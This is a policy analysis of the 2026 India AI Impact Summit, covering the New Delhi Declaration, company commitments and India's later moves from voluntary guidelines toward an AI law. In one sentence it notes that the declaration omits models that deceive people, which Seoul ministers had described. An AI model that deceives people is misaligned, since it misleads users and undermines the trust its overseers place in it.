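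Colombia seems to have been the last to join. An earlier copy, the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 89 names, including Bangladesh but not Colombia, Costa Rica or Guatemala. Some published figures are wrong. Bharadwaj gave 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, which counts the two organisations twice, and The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) contradicts its headline by giving 88 endorsers in the text.

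The final list is still by far the longest of any summit in the series. It includes all the G7 countries, as well as China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Türkiye, which signed at Bletchley but not in Paris, is missing again. Nigeria, a founding member of the public-interest AI platform launched in Paris, is also missing.

### How the United States came to endorse it

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. He spoke on 20 February, the day before the declaration came out, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, adding that the Trump administration had said so many times (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that AI governance had to be local and complained that international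 forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

He offered American technology instead. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes new loans for countries that buy American AI systems, a volunteer corps to help install them, and a scheme to include partner countries' AI companies in the export packages.

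Common Dreams took the speech to mean that the United States would stay out, as it had in Paris, but a day later the country was on the list of endorsers. Neither White House text mentions the declaration, so the reason for the endorsement has to be inferred from the declaration's wording, which gave Washington very little to object to. The declaration created no regulator, monitoring or duties. Its endorsers promised to respect "national sovereignty" and backed "industry-led voluntary measures", which is close to American policy.

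The New Delhi text contains none of the words that the Americans reportedly disliked in Paris (multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment). Where it comes near these subjects, it refers to "multistakeholder" cooperation, access for "all sections of society" and energy efficiency. It also omits "climate" and "equity", which Kratsios attacked as ideological obsessions. The drafters may not have had Washington in mind each time, but it is hard to believe that all of these omissions were accidental.

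Relations between India and the US were also improving. On the sidelines of the summit, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Fortune). That may have made it easier for the US to sign the declaration, though the declaration's text alone is enough to explain why it signed.

Britain's endorsement is harder to explain, because it had complained that the Paris text was too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. The New Delhi text contains almost nothing on global governance. It recognises the importance of security in AI systems, along with voluntary measures, technical solutions and suitable policy to support it, but never mentions national security.

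Bharadwaj read the American and British signatures as a sign that India had succeeded in balancing different approaches to AI. India did get rivals to sign the same declaration, which France could not, but they agreed to much less than the Paris text contained.

### What the declaration has in common with the guidelines

The declaration does not name MeitY's guidelines. Its conclusion mentions "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles", but only as a general description of what the summit might encourage.

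Both texts treat trust as the basis for adoption, call for training and wider access to computing power and other resources, and favour policy that leaves room for innovation. They also support voluntary measures by industry and call for AI that uses fewer resources.

The declaration omits the more distinctive Indian ideas. In place of digital public infrastructure, the core of the committee's case for the Global South, it refers to "robust digital infrastructure", which could equally mean cables and data centres. In place of the techno-legal approach, it refers to "the adoption of technical solutions". It has no counterpart to the incident database, the AI Governance Group or the complaint mechanisms. It also does not use the words "accountability", "fairness" or "transparency", though two of them appear in the names of the guidelines' seven sutras and all three appear in the official account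 of M.A.N.A.V.

The guidelines may have shaped the parts of the declaration that overlap with them, since MeitY led the work on both. But the Paris Statement had already covered wider access and the environment nine months before the guidelines came out, and companies had been making voluntary commitments at the summits since Seoul. The declaration contains no idea that only the guidelines could have supplied, so it probably didn't draw heavily on them. India mentioned the guidelines in its publicity for the summit, but other governments did not endorse them by endorsing the declaration.

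### Compared with the earlier summit texts

Bharadwaj counted how often each summit's main text refers to AI safety, and the trend is steep.

| Text | Countries | African states | References to AI safety | Main step on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | 3 | 15 | Shared research on frontier risks, with national policies to match |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 | 0 | 14 | Cooperation between AI safety institutes |
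| Paris Statement, 2025 | 58 | 7 | 6 | None new; noted earlier commitments |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 | 12 | 0 | Recognised a shared collection of tools and benchmarks |

A word count is a crude measure, because "secure", "trustworthy and robust" AI covers some of the same topics, but here it matches the content. The New Delhi text also omits the words "risk" and "harm", and it does not mention models that deceive people or help someone make a biological weapon, both of which ministers had described in Seoul less than two years earlier.

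None of the four texts creates a duty that a court could enforce, but the New Delhi Declaration is less specific than the texts from Bletchley and Seoul. A journalist could check whether the governments at Bletchley went on to test models, or whether the ministers at Seoul produced their risk thresholds, but it is difficult to think of anything a government could do that would break the New Delhi Declaration.

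### What the companies agreed to

Companies made their own promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Vaishnaw announced these on 19 February, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). Nidhi Singh counted 13 companies. *The Big Picture*, a note by the consultancy The Asia Group, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Canada's Cohere, and India's Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. No Indian company had been among the original signatories in Seoul.

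The companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their AI systems, so that governments and researchers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The Asia Group reported that these findings are due by the next summit. The companies also agreed to get better at testing how AI systems perform in under-represented languages and cultures. According to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, they keep "flexibility" over their tools and methods.

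Both promises could be useful. A labour ministry that wants to know whether accountants are handing their work to chatbots currently depends on whatever data the companies choose to release. But a company could reasonably say it had complied if it published a few favourable percentages, or used its own test to evaluate its model in one extra language. The New Delhi commitments also include no promise comparable to the one made in Seoul to hold back systems that were too risky.

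### The argument over the result

Mark Brakel is policy director at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He told Fortune that people had discussed risks in the corridors with more urgency than ever, "from child safety to national security risks to loss of control". He said none of this reached the official outcome, and the declaration's wording supports that claim.

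The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has warned about advanced AI for years, was less critical of the company commitments. "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign," he said. He hoped they would lead to binding international agreements, which seems optimistic given what the head of the American delegation had just told the summit.

Other critics thought business had taken over. Some policymakers told Nolan that the event often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment over two years. Two Indian conglomerates also made pledges, with Reliance promising $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. These figures can't simply be added because they cover different periods. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, said the photo opportunities made the summit look as if it were about "Silicon Valley’s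 Impact in India", but away from the cameras he saw "real hunger" to build open-source AI suited to local cultures.

Nidhi Singh argued for the summit's priorities. Earlier meetings had mostly asked how to develop and govern the most powerful models safely, a question for the few countries that have them. Singh's view was that most governments need to know how AI can reach people whom existing technology has served badly, and how to stop global rules from locking in the lead of today's developers. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute told NBC News that it was good for the world if people stopped seeing AI only as a race between the United States and China, and that India was rejecting that idea more confidently than any other country.

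This is a strong argument for the agenda, and the long list of endorsers suggests that many governments agree with it. It is a weaker defense of the declaration, which should then be judged on access, where it also offers little. Nolan reported that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and no endorser promised to share any of it. Access and safety also don't have to compete. A country that buys a foreign model to advise farmers or screen patients has good reason to want it tested first, and probably has less capacity than a rich country to do the testing. The Trusted AI Commons could help with that if governments fund it and keep it up to date, but the declaration leaves both entirely to them.

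## India's governance model after the summit

At the start of 2026, the Indian government still agreed with the guidelines that the country did not need a separate AI law. By July, officials were preparing to draft one, but by December the consultation paper meant to start the process was overdue.

### The position in December 2025

S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior official, told a business meeting on 16 December 2025 that the government would avoid new AI laws unless they were "absolutely necessary", according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025). He said India was already "a country with many laws" and that he was inclined not to add another.

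Three days later Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, formally told the upper house of Parliament that a horizontal law, one covering AI in every sector, was "not required at this stage". He also told Parliament that the guidelines created no statutory audits, appeals or oversight bodies. Because they are voluntary, they can't forbid anyone from deploying anything, despite the title of the official release, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). Only a regulator or an existing statute could stop a hospital from using an untested diagnostic system it had bought. The guidelines merely advise that high-risk uses in health or finance "may require additional safeguards".

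Prasada named the Digital Personal Data Protection Act as one of the laws that made a new one unnecessary. But eight months later, in August 2026, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described the Act's requirements on children's data and parental consent as awaiting full implementation.

### Binding rules on synthetic content

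The government regulated deepfakes without asking Parliament for a new law. On 10 February 2026, six days before the summit opened, MeitY amended its 2021 rules for online platforms to cover AI-generated content. The amendments took effect on 20 February, the day the summit was due to end. MeitY made them under existing powers in Section 87 of the Information Technology Act, according to LiveLaw's *Centre notifies IT rules amendment to regulate AI generated content* (2026).

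The rules define "synthetically generated information" as audio or visual material that an algorithm has created or altered so that it passes for a real person or event. They exempt routine editing, accessibility features, teaching material and good-faith technical corrections. The definition excludes written text, so it does not cover dangerous medical advice that a chatbot gives in writing.

Platforms must permanently label synthetic material. They must also attach information about its origin and take active steps to detect unlawful content, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). When a court or an authorised official flags illegal content, platforms have three hours to remove it. The limit used to be 36 hours, DW reported.

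In the earlier example, where a fraudster clones a man's face and voice to beg his relatives for money, the platform would now have to label the video and try to detect it without being told about it. If it failed, the three-hour deadline would start only after a court or official had acted, and by then the relatives might well have paid. The man could also complain directly to the platform, which now has less time to respond under the rules. That route does not seem to work reliably. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to take down deepfakes about Nitin Gadkari, a government minister, and asked why people had to go to court over clearly abusive material.

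MeitY soon proposed to tighten the rules again. Nadkarni's April *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* described draft changes that would keep a label on screen for the whole length of a video, where the February rules only required it to be "prominently visible". Platforms would also have to embed permanent identifiers that trace content to the system that made it. The Editors Guild of India and the digital publishers' body DIGIPUB saw the draft as a threat to press freedom and demanded that MeitY withdraw it unconditionally. The Software Freedom Law Centre, a digital rights group, warned of "unprecedented amounts of digital censorship". The continuous label was still a proposal in July.

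The drafting committee had called for immediate action on deepfakes, so the February rules do not contradict the guidelines. But the committee wanted its proposed AI Governance Group (AIGG) to review the law first, and MeitY issued the rules two months before it created the group. The rules are also India's closest example of the techno-legal approach in practice, since the label and the identifier are meant to stay attached to the content. However, a determined fraudster can remove these markers, as the committee had warned.

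### The group that replaced the AIGG

MeitY created the coordinating body on 13 April 2026 under a longer name, the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), a two-page memorandum, lists the group's members and tasks, which differ from the committee's proposal in several ways.

| | AIGG, as proposed | AIGEG, as created |
|---|---|---|
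| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | IT minister |
| Ministries and departments | IT, home affairs, external affairs, science, telecoms | IT, economic affairs, science, telecoms |
| Regulators | Telecoms, competition, data protection, and sector bodies such as the Reserve Bank | None |
| Other members | NITI Aayog | NITI Aayog, Principal Scientific Adviser, Chief Economic Adviser, National Security Council Secretariat |
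| Tasks | Coordination, compliance, emerging risks, gaps in the law | The same, plus jobs and a ten-year deployment plan |

The first six tasks come almost word for word from the guidelines. The other three are economic. The group has to plan AI deployment over the next decade, study the effects on jobs in advance, and sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The sorting depends on whether India has the necessary data, skills and legal framework, and whether it can help workers adjust. A system that could replace call-centre staff might work perfectly and still be deferred because the staff had no other jobs to go to. This approach is sensible given India's labour market, but it doesn't assess how much harm a system could do to the people it makes decisions about, which the risk framework the committee wanted was supposed to do.

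The biggest change is that regulators such as the Reserve Bank, which are still responsible for enforcement, have no seat in the group meant to coordinate them. Nadkarni reported that their exclusion had raised doubts about how comprehensive the arrangement was. The foreign ministry has no seat either, although one of the group's tasks is to develop India's position on AI governance.

Control has moved towards MeitY. Under the original plan, a scientific adviser from outside the ministry would have run the main group. Instead, MeitY's minister chairs it, its junior minister is vice-chair and its secretary convenes meetings. The secretary also chairs the new expert committee that advises the group, according to MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026). Balaraman Ravindran, who led the drafting of the guidelines, is a member of the committee, and three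 seats went to associations of software companies, data security firms and hardware manufacturers. A minister can probably get more done than an adviser, but the ministry responsible for promoting AI now also leads the official review of its risks.

Nadkarni's April column said the two bodies were implementing guidelines "released during the AI Impact Summit earlier this year". The government's February explainer had suggested the same wrong date.

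### Progress on the other short-term actions

The guidelines' action plan gave no dates, so it is hard to call any item overdue, but there is enough evidence on several items to judge their progress.

| Short-term action | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Set up a coordinating group | Done in April, with changes |
| Set up an expert committee | Done in April |
| Expand computing power, data and models | Under way; 9.3 million hours of chip time approved for 237 projects |
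| Put safety tools into use | Under way; 13 research projects |
| Adopt voluntary frameworks | Partly done, through the company commitments at the summit |
| Look for gaps in the law | Under way; MeitY announced consultations in July |
| Settle who is liable | Not done by July |

The figures for computing and research come from the government's late-July progress report to Parliament, which Nadkarni summarised. The report also recorded 20 proposals for Indian-built language models, 686 fellowships and 27 data and AI laboratories, with another 188 to come. The 13 safety projects cover subjects such as bias, deepfake detection and risk assessment. Funding research on risk assessment is only a step towards a national framework.

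Nadkarni's August account of what India had built does not mention two other items, the database of AI incidents and a circular explaining which existing laws apply to AI. The account is a newsletter column, so the omission is weak evidence that they did not exist. The database is the more important of the two because the committee wanted to base decisions about regulation on records of actual harm in India.

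The position on liability has barely changed. During the parliamentary session that opened on 20 July, the MP Manish Tewari asked whether chatbots count as "intermediaries", the category that Section 79 protects. Prasada replied that it depended on the service, what the AI system does and which provisions apply. That may be accurate, but companies and injured users still can't tell in advance whether a particular chatbot qualifies.

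Copyright policy has also stalled. The drafting committee had left the question of training AI on protected work to a separate government panel, which finished its first paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. By October the panel had still not prepared it, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). While that paper was pending, the Delhi High Court on 24 July refused the news agency ANI a temporary order against OpenAI, on the preliminary finding that the company's storage of ANI's articles for training fell within an existing copyright exception. The drafting committee had thought that exception might not cover many kinds of AI training. If the court's view survives a full hearing, India may need a new exception less than the committee supposed.

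### The turn towards a law

The first sign of a change came two weeks after MeitY created the AIGEG. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that unnamed senior officials expected the group to push for a single legal framework covering companies that build language models and chatbots. The framework would apply to any company offering AI services in India. One official said the rules for internet companies did not fit AI, which posed "a different set of challenges".

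IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said much the same in public in June, telling the news agency PTI that India's information technology law was written long before the current wave of AI and that a new framework might be necessary. On 3 July, Krishnan went further, saying "Probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation," according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). He said his ministry could prepare a draft but he could not say when a law would appear. On 9 July, he said MeitY would start talking to interested groups and drafting.

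On 8 October the minister, Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. He called safety "the most important point" and said the paper would also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological harm and skills (The New Indian Express, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*, 2026). The paper would "form the basis for the regulations on AI", he said (Aryan, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). On 23 October he told a conference that the risks of AI now warranted a law, but promised the paper only "in the coming weeks" (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026).

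The one-month period ended on 8 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper was late and linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. MeitY's explanation is believable, since a paper drafted in October could easily look dated by December. However, it would be a better reason for delaying a bill, because a consultation paper is meant to ask questions, and new models would be a good reason to ask them sooner.

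Officials have not fully explained why they changed their minds. Deepfakes are an obvious possible reason. Vaishnaw called them a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society", but in July Krishnan said that existing law had so far been adequate to deal with them. There were also other pressures over the summer. MeitY had sent Meta a notice about paid advertisements containing child sexual abuse material, and researchers later found that AI-generated abusive advertisements were still appearing on its services. Three MPs proposed their own bills on children's online safety, though none is likely to pass. These episodes may have made a law more attractive, but no official has cited them as the reason.

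### Has India abandoned the guidelines?

The argument that India's governance model has changed rests on the government's shift on legislation. In December it told Parliament that it did not need a new law, and within seven months it was preparing one. The action plan had left new laws to its last phase, and the committee expected voluntary measures to produce evidence for binding rules. Most of the earlier steps were incomplete or had not visibly begun when Krishnan spoke in July.

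However, the committee never ruled out a law, and the same action plan provided for new laws as risks emerged. Krishnan said of the change that he and Vaishnaw had always planned to look at regulation "when the time is right". The compliance schedule the committee had suggested would also have fallen due between August and November 2026. Vaishnaw made his promise of a consultation paper during that period, though he did not connect the two.

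His language in October was still close to the guidelines. He said that technology "cannot be regulated by law alone", called for a techno-legal solution, and wanted industry to take "the primary responsibility" for the risks. A separate law would not have to be strict. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* describe a Japanese AI law, passed in May 2025, that relies on non-binding guidelines and voluntary compliance. South Korea's law covers high-impact systems and carries fines.

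The second reading is better supported so far, but only as a description of what the guidelines permit. It does not show that the government followed the plan, because the government reached the final phase early and without publishing the kind of evidence that the committee thought should come first. The bill's contents will matter more than its existence. A law that defined developers and deployers and divided liability between them would do what the committee asked for, even if the committee had expected to do it by amending the Information Technology Act. Requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a model would go against the committee's advice to avoid mandatory approvals unless they were necessary.

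### What this means for the model abroad

At the launch, officials predicted that other countries would follow India's example. Prasada's December statement and the two April memoranda name no government that had done so, but these were domestic documents, so the omission is only weak evidence that none had.

It would also be hard to tell whether another country had copied India's model, because voluntary AI governance was common before November 2025, as the committee's own survey shows. Singapore had voluntary frameworks and tools for testing AI systems, New Zealand had a charter for government algorithms, and Britain was applying broad principles through its existing regulators. A developing country that published a list of principles and asked companies to regulate themselves could have got the idea from any of them. Better evidence of Indian influence would be a framework that used the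 seven sutras, built AI services on digital public infrastructure, or took the techno-legal approach.

The domestic change complicates the offer. A government that adopted the guidelines in full at the end of 2025 would have accepted the judgement that existing laws were enough for the time being, which India's IT minister no longer holds. It might do better to copy the February rules, which give platforms specific duties and a deadline, but it would need a law like the Information Technology Act to base them on and would face the same argument about censorship. Brazil was already considering a different approach when the guidelines came out, with a bill that would sort AI systems by risk and set obligations for each category.

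Vaishnaw's October appeal to other countries was also narrower than the one officials had made at the launch. He asked the countries with the world's top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. That group would exclude most of the Global South.
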